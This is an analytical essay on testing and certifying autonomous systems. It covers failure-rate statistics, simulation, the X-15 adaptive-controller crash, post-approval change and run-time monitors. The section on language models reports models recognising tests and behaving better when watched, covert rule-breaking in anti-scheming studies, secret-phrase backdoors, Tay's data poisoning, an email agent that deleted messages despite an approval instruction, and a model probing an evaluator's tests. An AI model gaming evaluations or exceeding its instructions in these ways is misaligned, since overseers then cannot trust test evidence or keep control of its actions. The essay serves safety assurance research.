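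Wojton and Porter therefore want testers to build a model of what causes the system's decisions. The model should cover how the system perceives its situation, what goal it pursues and which procedure it chooses. Testers should then design scenarios that could prove the model wrong. For the vehicle, they might use a flat edge with high contrast and a raised edge with low contrast.

A vehicle that leaves the road may have failed to see the edge, or may have seen it and chosen the wrong response. The two faults look the same from outside but need different repairs. Telling them apart requires what Wojton and Porter call "cognitive instrumentation", which records a system's internal decisions. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), at the same institute, had already argued in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* that testers could not validate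 decision-making by watching a system perform in a limited set of scenarios. They add that a system's own explanation of its behaviour does not solve the problem, because testers must then check whether the explanation is true.

This work is easier when a system is divided into modules that engineers can check in turn, such as one that detects edges, another that assembles them into shapes and a third that identifies the object. A single large learned network has no such divisions, and Wojton and Porter expect that modelling its decisions would take much more data.

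Their claim about black boxes is too strong if taken literally. A pollster can estimate an election result from a random sample without knowing why anyone votes that way. Similarly, the 3/*n* rule works for a black box if testers draw their trials at random from its actual use. But the resulting estimate applies only to that use. To predict how the vehicle will behave in a new country, or against an enemy who paints false road edges, testers need to know what it responds to. Authorities usually have to decide about conditions that testers have not sampled, so the argument about black boxes still applies to most certification.

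### Simulation and its validity

Simulation can greatly reduce the time that testing takes. If a developer's computers can simulate a million hours of operation every hour, three billion hours will take about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but pointed out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the oracle (which judges if each result is correct) and the software that runs the tests can be trusted.

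Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a simulator includes everything that could make a system fail. No number of runs without a failure can remove the remaining 1% of doubt, because a simulator that lacked the relevant condition would also produce such runs. The simulated landings of the Hakuto-R M1 lunar craft lacked a relevant condition in this way.

A simulator can be accurate in everything it models and still omit a detail that affects how the system behaves. In an example from Wojton and Porter, a system judges whether a vehicle is a threat partly by the angle of its gun barrel. The simulator models the sensor's physics correctly but never changes the barrel's angle, so the tests cannot show how the system responds when the angle changes.

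Testers therefore need to know what drives the system's decisions before they can judge the simulator. They also need simulated results before they can safely try the system in the real world. Wojton and Porter suggest working in rounds. Testers start with a rough model of how the system makes decisions, simulate the system's behaviour, run limited live tests, compare the live and simulated results, and improve both the model and the simulator.

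In one example, a simulation is acceptable if its probabilities are within ten percentage points of the live ones. This may be adequate for a behaviour that occurs half the time. But if the simulated probability of a failure is one in a million, the live probability could be a thousand times higher and still be well within the tolerance.

Waymo has used simulation to study fatal crashes, which are too rare to study from its road data. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced a driver who had to respond. This is evidence that the cars avoid many of the mistakes that cause fatal crashes between human drivers. It cannot show how often the cars would cause deaths through mistakes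 that people seldom make, because the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had.

### Searching for failures

Testers can also search for failures deliberately, a method that Haugh and colleagues call adversarial testing. They might start with a scenario in which a car narrowly avoids a pedestrian, then move the pedestrian closer or dim the light until the car fails. One failure can be more useful to engineers than a thousand clean runs because it proves that a fault exists and gives them something to repair.

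A search that finds no failures does not by itself give a failure rate, because the testers did not choose the cases at random. They can calculate one if they know how common the cases are. Suppose a car might hit a pedestrian only in heavy rain at night, which accounts for one trip in 10,000. If testers run 3,000 such trips without a collision, the upper limit for those conditions is one in 1,000. The limit across all trips is

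1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million

Random testing would need 30 million trips without a collision to show the same thing. The smaller number is enough only if the car is safe in all other conditions. If it also fails to detect pedestrians in low winter sun, the calculation leaves those collisions out.

Engineers can test a bridge by loading it far beyond its normal traffic. If it holds, they can be confident about lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this doesn't work for software, because software usually fails under particular combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress gets too high. For example, a self-driving car that drives safely through a blizzard may still fail to recognise a traffic cone on a sunny day.

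### Adding earlier evidence

Developers know something about a driverless car before they put it on the road, and Bayesian statistics can combine this prior knowledge with test results. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes this approach as more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's, which considers only a car's mileage. The writer and colleagues studied how much driving adds to developers' existing confidence. They found that the answer depended heavily on that initial confidence and that strong claims were still hard to prove.

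Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system has no serious fault, and then run it for 3,000 hours without a failure. Their new confidence depends on how often such a fault would cause a failure.

| Average time between failures, if the fault exists | Confidence after 3,000 clean hours |
|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 99.4% |
| 100,000 hours | 90.3% |
| 1 billion hours | 90.0% |

Passing the test is convincing evidence against frequent faults but almost no evidence against rare ones, so nearly all confidence that a system has no rare faults has to come from sources other than the test.

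The developer's record is one possible source of evidence. If all *n* systems built with a method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next will succeed at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For ten systems, that is 92%. A developer would need nearly a thousand successes to reach 99.9%, and all of those systems would have to be similar to the new one.

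Compliance with a good engineering standard is another source of confidence. But in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronics, still had not agreed on what compliance showed about a system's reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical systems, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. A formal proof can further raise confidence in parts that have an exact specification.

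The level of reliability engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect. They may be able to support a much stronger claim about a few lines of code that shut down a reactor than about an air traffic control network. Later writers often cited the 1993 paper as if it had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini reject that reading.

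### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

With a language model, unlike a car, testers can estimate how likely a harmful answer is without waiting for one to occur. This is possible because the model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would make a model show an unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. They found that the highest probability in a set of queries rises predictably as the set grows. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the behaviour and the worst of 10,000 has a one-in-a-million chance. A tester can extend the trend to estimate the chance for the worst of ten million. Their forecasts worked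 for sets of queries up to a thousand times larger than the ones they had tested.

This improves on counting failures because the probabilities can reveal a danger before it has produced any bad answers. Ten thousand clean answers would show only that the failure rate is probably below about one in 3,300. Like Butler and Finelli's projection from repaired bugs, however, the forecast depends on the trend continuing. It also assumes that future users will ask the same sorts of questions as those in the test. If a model misbehaves only when a query contains a secret phrase, and no test query comes close to it, the trend will not reveal the danger.

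### Models that recognise tests

Test evidence also depends on the system behaving the same way in use as in testing. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during those tests. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one test and one real transcript, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.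 Models have become much more capable since, so current ones would probably score higher.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that recognising a test can change what a model does. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

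The effect on the 3/*n* rule is easy to calculate in an extreme case. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the others provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so the upper limit after *n* clean tests becomes

3 ÷ (*n*(1 − *r*))

With 30,000 tests and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 10,000 if the model recognises none of the tests and one in 1,000 if it recognises 90% of them. If it recognises them all, the tests set no limit, however many there are. Testers cannot reliably measure *r*, the share of tests the model recognises, by reading its reasoning, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

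Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use, though an agent may still notice that a bank account or a colleague is fake. They can also study the model in other ways, such as by training it on invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did. Monitoring after release provides evidence from real use, but it reveals failures only after they have happened.

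## Systems that change after they have been approved

Tests and proofs describe a system as it was when engineers examined it. An adaptable system may have changed since then, and how much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on what changed.

### Four kinds of change

| Kind of change | What changes | How fast | Which earlier evidence still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controller retunes itself | A few numbers that set how strongly it reacts | Fractions of a second to minutes | Checks of the code and the retuning rule; a stability proof, while its assumptions hold |
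| A model keeps training in use | Its weights, the numbers it has learned from data | Hours to weeks | Checks of the hardware and the training software; tests of the old weights are only a guide to the new ones |
| An agent gathers memory or context | The text it works from, while its weights stay fixed | Seconds, though saved notes may last for months | Tests of the model with similar text; limits on which tools it can use |
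| The maker sends an update | Anything in the software | All at once, often every few weeks | Tests of the parts that the update does not affect, if engineers can show which those are |

A model that keeps training can go wrong even if nobody changes its code. Vassev and Hinchey, in *Adaptation to the Unforeseen*, give the example of a spam filter that learns from its user's habits. The user deletes messages after reading them, the filter treats the deletions as a sign of spam, and it starts hiding mail that the user wants. Other people can also influence the training deliberately. One case of data poisoning that Wojton and Porter list is Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that began posting abuse in 2016 after users sent it abusive messages. Frequent retraining also leaves little time to test each version. If the warehouse robot retrained every night and made 100 deliveries a day, the 3/*n* rule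 could never show that any one version blocked exits on fewer than 3% of deliveries.

An AI agent can change its behaviour while its weights stay the same, because its response depends on three things:

response = *f*(weights, context, request)

An agent's behaviour can change even when its weights do not, because it also depends on the context, which includes the user's instructions, the pages the agent has read and any notes it has saved. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described an example in February 2026. Her agent had handled a small practice inbox well for weeks. She then gave it her real inbox and told it to wait for her approval before acting, but it began deleting messages. According to Yue, the larger inbox had made the agent compress its context, and the compressed version had lost her instruction. The weeks of practice were good evidence only of how the agent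 would handle inboxes small enough to fit in its context without compression.

### How the X-15's controller tuned itself

The best-documented fatal accident involving a self-tuning controller happened to the X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at 45,000 feet, and it could then climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air for the tail surfaces to push against. On the way down the air thickens quickly, so the same movement of the tail has a much larger effect.

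A controller's gain is how far it moves the tail for a given amount of unwanted rotation. A simplified model shows why the gain has to change with height. If *g* is the gain and *b* is the effect of the tail, each correction leaves

new error = (1 − *gb*) × old error

High up, *b* might be 0.1. A gain of 5 then makes *gb* equal to 0.5, so each correction halves the error. Lower down, *b* might be 0.5, and the same gain makes *gb* equal to 2.5. Each correction then overshoots and leaves an error 1.5 times as large in the opposite direction, so the swings grow until something limits them or breaks.

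The pilot selected the gains on two of the three X-15s. The third had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised the gain until the tail surfaces just began to oscillate, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. The designers did not need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics, because the controller found the right gain by itself.

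The adaptive system worked well for most of its 65 flights. During re-entry, it damped unwanted motion earlier than the fixed-gain system did, and one pilot called it "vastly superior" both in that phase and in flight above the atmosphere. Only two lasting failures affected its performance. It compensated for other faults so well that pilots generally did not notice them, which helped in flight but hid evidence of the faults.

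A large command could saturate the controller's electronics and mask the small oscillation used to set the gain. The gain could then rise too far, and the tail would swing back and forth at its maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. Because the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, saturation in one could leave no control over the other. On two flights the pilot briefly lost control of roll for this reason.

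### The flight of 15 November 1967

One minute after launch on Major Michael Adams's seventh X-15 flight, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on for the flight computer and instruments. Adams then rocked the wings as planned, but the movement was two or three times too large, and the aircraft began to drift off its heading. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, is the source for these timings.

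Michael Adams's X-15 was pointing 15 degrees off course when it reached its peak altitude of 266,000 feet, according to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*. The control room had no heading display. A controller told Adams that he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before Adams reported a spin.

The aircraft came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down in a steep dive. Adams still had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. But seven seconds after the spin ended, the MH-96 began to oscillate. The oscillation stopped the controller from reducing its gain as the air thickened, and the aircraft pitched up and down with forces above 15 g. It broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, killing Adams.

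| Origin | What contributed to the accident |
|---|---|
| Electrical | Arcing in the experiment disturbed the controls and the instrument computer |
| Controller | A failure in the MH-96 interfered with the pilot's control; its later oscillation destroyed the aircraft |
| Display | One instrument showed different information in two modes, and there was no reliable backup at high altitude |
| Pilot | Adams apparently responded to the instrument as if it were in its usual mode, and left the MH-96 on when he took manual control of the thrusters |
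| Ground control | Staff saw erratic data and knew about the warning lights, but did not abort the mission |
| Management | Nobody required environmental tests of the experiment, because it was not "flight critical" |

NASA's accounts differ on the pilot's role. The original accident board attributed Adams's failure to correct the heading to distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb, and concluded that he had no reliable control during the electrical disturbance. In both accounts, the controller caused the final break-up. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also stresses electrical power and instrument failures, along with oversights in the design of the pilot-machine interface.

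The X-15 accident probably required both an electrical fault and a problem with the adaptive controller. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* identifies the fault as the initiating event and the controller as a contributor. The arcing may have put Adams into the spin, and the oscillation may have kept him from surviving it. A caption on Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* attributes the accident only to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller", which leaves out how the aircraft got into the spin.

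*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace flight to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. Few crewed aircraft have ever had such a controller, so the absence of other fatal accidents is weak evidence that these controllers are safe.

### What a stability proof assumes

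Later researchers designed adaptive controllers around mathematical proofs of stability. A simple version shows what such a proof covers. Suppose a controller must make an aircraft's roll rate *x* follow a target *m*, which responds smoothly to the pilot's command *r*:

rate of change of *m* = −*m* + *r*

The aircraft itself follows a rule with an unknown number *a*, where *u* is the action of the control surfaces:

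rate of change of *x* = *ax* + *u*

The controller sets *u* = *r* − *kx*. If *k* were equal to *a* + 1, the aircraft would respond exactly like the target. The controller does not know this ideal value, *k*<sub>0</sub>, so it adjusts *k* according to the error *e* = *x* − *m*:

rate of change of *k* = γ*ex*

Here γ is the learning rate, which sets how fast the controller adapts. To prove stability, engineers combine the error and the mistake in *k* into one quantity:

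*V* = *e*² + (*k* − *k*<sub>0</sub>)² ÷ γ

If *k*<sub>0</sub> is constant, the terms containing *k* cancel and *V* changes at a rate of −2*e*², which is never positive. *V* therefore cannot grow, so the error and *k* both remain bounded. The proof covers every starting error and every value of *a*.

If *k*<sub>0</sub> is changing, one term no longer cancels:

rate of change of *V* = −2*e*² + 2(*k*<sub>0</sub> − *k*) × (rate of change of *k*<sub>0</sub>) ÷ γ

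If *e* is 0.1, γ is 1, *k* is 1 below its ideal value, and the ideal value is rising by 0.5 a second, then *V* grows at a rate of 0.98. This does not prove that the aircraft will crash, but the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee assumes that the unknown quantities are constant or change slowly compared with the aircraft's own motion, as Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues state in *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*. Sudden damage to a wing breaks that assumption.

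Faster learning, with γ at 100, makes *V* shrink again in the same example. But the proof also ignores the fact that real control surfaces move late and at a limited speed, and a controller that adapts too fast can make them oscillate. If the surfaces deliver a different action from the one commanded, the difference adds another term that can make *V* grow. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) links such rate limits to oscillations between pilot and aircraft, and to crashes during the development of Sweden's Gripen fighter.

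The MH-96 did not use this update rule, but it met similar conditions in its last dive, when the effect of the tail was changing quickly and the control surfaces were moving at their maximum speed. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) describes a newer controller for the X-15 that allows for limits on how far the surfaces can move. Each assumption that researchers remove makes the proof more useful, but it still applies only if the remaining assumptions hold in flight.

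### What later flight tests found

NASA returned to adaptive control because it might save a damaged aircraft. In 2006 its pilots flew a modified F-15 whose neural network adjusted the controls in flight. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues simulated damage by locking one half of the horizontal tail (*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*). They had to replace part of the original design with a conventional yaw controller because the adaptive system had not reduced the unwanted coupling between axes.

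Compensating for damage also put the aircraft's surfaces in unusual positions. With the left half of the tail locked four degrees from its normal position, the right half moved three degrees further to balance the aircraft, and each aileron moved more than five and a half degrees. Such combinations could overload parts of the structure, so the team flew only manoeuvres with predicted loads within 70% of the design limit. Earlier evidence about a structure may therefore need checking again even when only the software has changed.

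Schaefer and colleagues later compared three adaptive controllers on an F/A-18. In one simulated failure, which made the aircraft pitch when it rolled, the most complex controller improved the pilots' ratings from Level 2 (acceptable with extra effort) to Level 1 (satisfactory). The more complex controllers generally performed better but took more work to verify. The ratings came from only two or three pilots for each failure. At the time, the US Federal Aviation Administration had not certified any adaptive controller for commercial aircraft.

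In *Complexity and Pilot Workload Metrics for the Evaluation of Adaptive Flight Controls* (2014), Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues warn that adaptation can introduce annoying changes in how an aircraft handles, and offer a scale for rating them. In *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, Orr and VanZwieten consider many adaptive methods unusable on high-risk vehicles because engineers cannot analyse their stability in enough detail. NASA nevertheless chose adaptive control for its Space Launch System rocket, borrowing ideas from the X-15. On the rocket, adaptive control adjusts a conventional controller instead of replacing it.

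### The forecast that field learning was far off

Wojton and Porter told the Air Force's advisers in 2020 that systems that keep evolving in service were "probably a far horizon". They compared the F-35A fighter with OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. The Air Force's entire planned fleet of F-35As would have to fly for 200 years to match the program's training hours. People learned far faster, and one human team found a way to counter the program within a single game.

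The comparison assumes that a system starts from nothing and learns only from its own hours of operation. It still looks sound for a fighter that learns that way, but it fits popular software less well. Cursor, which makes coding tools, wrote in September 2025 that it was retraining its autocomplete model several times a day on users' reactions. The model was handling more than 400 million requests a day, so data was not scarce.

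Language-model agents avoid the problem differently, by adapting without retraining. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 model, given access to files, wrote itself a navigation guide while playing a Pokémon game. Such an agent does not need centuries of practice because earlier training has taught it to read and use notes. The adaptation can also be unwelcome, as when, in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol used its submissions to learn about METR's tests.

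The forecast was therefore too pessimistic about adaptation in general, though Wojton and Porter had limited it to the learning methods of the time. Their other claim has proved more accurate. They wrote that "online learning is really just online change", because nothing guarantees that the change is an improvement, and that a system that learns online would need continuous recertification.

They proposed dividing that work into three levels, which they borrowed from military maintenance:

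- **Organizational:** troops in the field run quick checks that critical decisions are still within acceptable limits.
- **Intermediate:** experts or the maker's representatives examine particular parts of the model and recertify them.
- **Depot:** the maker combines what the systems have learned into an upgrade for the whole fleet, which then goes through formal testing and certification.

For an agent with saved notes, the quick check might be a fixed set of tasks that it must complete correctly each morning with its notes loaded. This would take minutes and might catch a corrupted note, but it would miss one that matters only in situations the tasks don't cover. A thorough check would take the agent out of service for longer. Wojton and Porter also suggest treating a new system somewhat like a trainee, starting it on limited tasks under supervision and giving it riskier ones as evidence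 builds up. The comparison with people is limited because a model's skills can change overnight, which rarely happens with a surgeon's.

### Freezing, approved ranges and retesting

The simplest response is to freeze the model before approval. Everyone then uses the version the authority examined, and test results can accumulate. But the system can no longer adjust when conditions change. The camera system that made more errors in a wetter city would keep making them, and a frozen controller would lose the improvement NASA's pilots found after simulated damage. Freezing an AI agent also requires the operator to clear or restrict its memory, so the agent may repeat mistakes it had learned to avoid.

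An authority can instead approve a range of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical software through a "predetermined change control plan". Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software two years later. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of software that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it for new scanners, provided that the retrained version still detects a stated share of cases.

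This requires more work before approval, and it helps only with changes the maker can foresee. Small changes can also add up. If each update is allowed to detect one percentage point fewer cases than the version before it, ten updates could lower detection by ten points even though each one passes. Comparing each version with the original prevents this. Vassev and Hinchey propose a similar boundary, which only people could widen, for systems that adapt by themselves. They add that attackers who know how a system adapts can exploit it, so publishing the permitted range also carries a risk.

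Retesting after each update places no limit on what can be changed, but it takes time, and the system keeps running with the old fault until the tests are finished. Waymo's school-bus fix reached the last car 18 days after the company decided on it. A year of testing might have revealed more about the new software, but the cars would have continued to pass stopped buses during that year. Engineers can save time by repeating only the tests that a change might affect, but they may misjudge which tests those are.

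Repeated testing also gives bad updates more chances to pass. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a maker tries 20 such versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%

The maker can reduce this risk by testing the selected version again on new data, which adds expense to every release. Topcu and colleagues conclude that assurance is "not once and for all", and they want the argument for a system's safety to be revised openly as conditions change. Someone must therefore fund new evidence for as long as the system is in use.

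## Monitors and backup controllers that act while the system runs

Run-time assurance aims to use simpler components to stop a system from doing harm, which would make retesting the whole system after every update less important. A monitor checks each action before the system carries it out, and a backup controller takes over if the action would be dangerous. Engineers keep the monitor and backup controller small, and verify them instead of the complex system.

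Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Test & Evaluation, Validation & Verification*, a US defence page about uncrewed aircraft, suggests this approach where exhaustive checks and statistical tests are not enough.

### The Simplex rule

The best-known design is Simplex, which *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* traces to work by Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s and 2000s. It pairs a main controller that performs well but has not been fully verified with a backup that may perform poorly but can be shown to be safe. Crenshaw (2008) says the system keeps the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) treats Simplex as the form of run-time assurance in which the monitor responds to danger by handing control to a trusted controller.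 A monitor could also respond in other ways.

The monitor has to act while the backup controller can still prevent harm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The recoverable set consists of every state from which the backup, if it took over at once, would keep the system out of harm from then on, so it excludes states like the car's.

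The Simplex rule has four steps, which the system repeats many times a second:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that this action would produce by the next check.
3. If that state is in the recoverable set, the machine carries out the action.
4. If it is not, the machine carries out the backup's action instead.

Safety follows if the system starts in the recoverable set, the monitor's information and predictions are correct, and the backup never takes the system out of the set. If *R* is the recoverable set, *b*(*x*) is the backup's action in state *x*, and *F* gives the next state, the last condition is

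if *x* is in *R*, then *F*(*x*, *b*(*x*)) is in *R*

Step 3 allows only actions that keep the system in *R*, and the backup's action in step 4 also keeps it there. The system is therefore in *R* at every check, however long it runs. This is an invariant, like the one that kept the braking robot from hitting the wall.

The argument does not depend on the main controller, which could be a neural network or a human pilot. A developer could retrain the network every night without repeating the proof, as long as the retraining did not affect the brakes, the sensors or anything else that the monitor's predictions depend on. Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. If it kept proposing dangerous actions, the backup would interrupt so often that the machine, though safe, would be useless.

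The monitor and the backup can have faults too, and Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" A second monitor would need a third to check it, and so on. The usual answer is to make the switching logic simple enough to prove correct. Its specification is exact, so AI tools that make proofs easier to write should help more here than with a vague requirement such as "drive considerately".

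Engineers can work out the recoverable set in advance for a simple machine. For an aircraft over mountains, the monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends safely. Safe end states include a car at rest, an aircraft circling at a safe height and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. The simulation may become less accurate the further ahead it runs.

### Stopping a car in time

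Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, or about 45 miles per hour. Its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow it at 6 m/s². Until they respond, the car keeps its speed. The distance it needs to stop is

20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 ≈ 43 m

The monitor must therefore act before the clear distance ahead falls below 43 metres. At 10 m/s, the car would need only about 13 metres. In general, the recoverable set contains every combination of speed *v* and clear distance *d* for which

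*d* ≥ 0.5*v* + *v*² ÷ 12

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers about two metres between checks, so the monitor has to predict the car's state at the next check.

| Clear distance now | Proposed action | Clear distance at the next check | Distance needed to stop from there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 58.0 m | 44.1 m | Accelerate |
| 46 m | Hold speed | 44.0 m | 43.3 m | Hold speed |
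| 46 m | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 44.0 m | 44.1 m | Brake |
| 45 m | Hold speed | 43.0 m | 43.3 m | Brake |

In the third row, the proposed acceleration is only slightly too high, but the Simplex rule responds with full braking. A gentler method, which Hobbs and colleagues call active set invariance filtering, changes the proposed action as little as possible. Here it would reduce the acceleration from 2 m/s² to about 1.7 m/s². The ride is smoother, but the method usually needs more computing power.

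The system also needs a rule for when to return control to the main controller. If it hands back control as soon as the danger passes, the main controller may accelerate again, and the car will lurch between accelerating and braking. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as a wide margin of clear road.

The guarantee depends on the braking rate that the monitor assumes. On a wet road the brakes might slow the car at only 3 m/s², and it would need about 77 metres to stop. A monitor that still assumed 6 m/s² would start braking at 43 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s. Engineers could set the monitor for the worst road the car might meet, but the car would then need 77 clear metres on dry roads too, and would brake for many obstacles that it could easily have avoided later.

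### When the monitor shares the system's blind spot

Now suppose the road is dry and a white lorry has stopped across it. The car's perception software mistakes the side of the lorry for sky and reports 200 metres of clear road. The main controller proposes to hold its speed. The monitor uses the same report, compares 200 metres with 43 and allows the action. It keeps allowing it even when the lorry is less than 43 metres away, and the car hits the lorry without slowing down. The proof is still valid, but it applies only when the monitor has the correct clear distance.

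A monitor that relies on the main system's perception may learn of a hazard too late to prevent a crash. In the Uber crash in Tempe, the software did not judge any object to be in the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 30 metres away. With the brakes in the example above, a monitor using that information could not have stopped the car in time, but it could have cut the impact speed from about 20 m/s to about 12 m/s.

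Engineers can give the monitor its own sensors, such as a separate radar that measures distance without classifying objects. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a research workshop report, describes a planned nuclear inspection robot whose safety system must be physically separate from and independent of its control system. Separate sensors help less if fog or an attacker can affect them and the main system's sensors at once. A radar that cannot classify objects may make a car brake for a drain cover.

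A faulty sensor can also make the backup dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a fault in a fighter's navigation system could make an automatic recovery roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Engineers therefore check the monitor's inputs. One check confirms that each component is still sending signals, and another, a "reasonableness check", rejects values outside a plausible range. But a reasonableness check can be wrong, as the altitude filter on the Hakuto-R M1 lander was.

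### The record of automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-known evidence that a monitor and backup can save lives comes from fighter aircraft. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is designed to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, it relies on satellite positioning and a digital map of the terrain. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began at that moment. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls an F-16's wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

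In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying another aircraft, saw the danger in time and radioed three times for him to recover, but could not take control of the student's aircraft. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

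*Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, says the system has saved 13 pilots in 12 incidents. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says it has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Neither page is dated, so one count may simply be more recent. AFRL also attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to collisions with the ground and says the system can prevent 98% of these collisions. Together, these figures imply that it could prevent about 74% of F-16 fatalities.

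The saves alone cannot establish the 98% figure. Even if the system had worked in all of its first 12 real emergencies, that record would show with 95% confidence only that it fails in less than about 22% of emergencies. The estimate must depend on other evidence, such as flight tests and studies of past crashes. Still, the 2016 recovery is hard to attribute to anything but the system, because the pilot was unconscious and could not have pulled up himself.

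The record also comes from guarding a human pilot, not a learned controller. The Simplex argument applies equally to both, but a learned controller might get into trouble far more often. Slides in Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describe a demonstration with a controller trained only on afternoon data. At noon, a monitor slowed or stopped the vehicle when it was likely to stray too far from its track. The monitor only had to detect that the vehicle was going off course, not that the light had changed. This shows that the design can work, but it is much weaker evidence than twelve saves over years of service.

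### False alarms

The three main requirements for Auto GCAS, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, and it can't prevent collisions when it is off. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's opinion that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

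The designers therefore had to find out when a recovery would annoy an alert pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying, which gives them less protection.

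False alarms can outnumber real ones even when both are rare. Suppose a car encounters a real emergency once in 100,000 hours and its monitor brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours. There will be 100 needless stops for every emergency, and in each one a car behind might run into it. Uber's one-second suppression of braking reduced this danger but increased the danger of braking too late in a real emergency.

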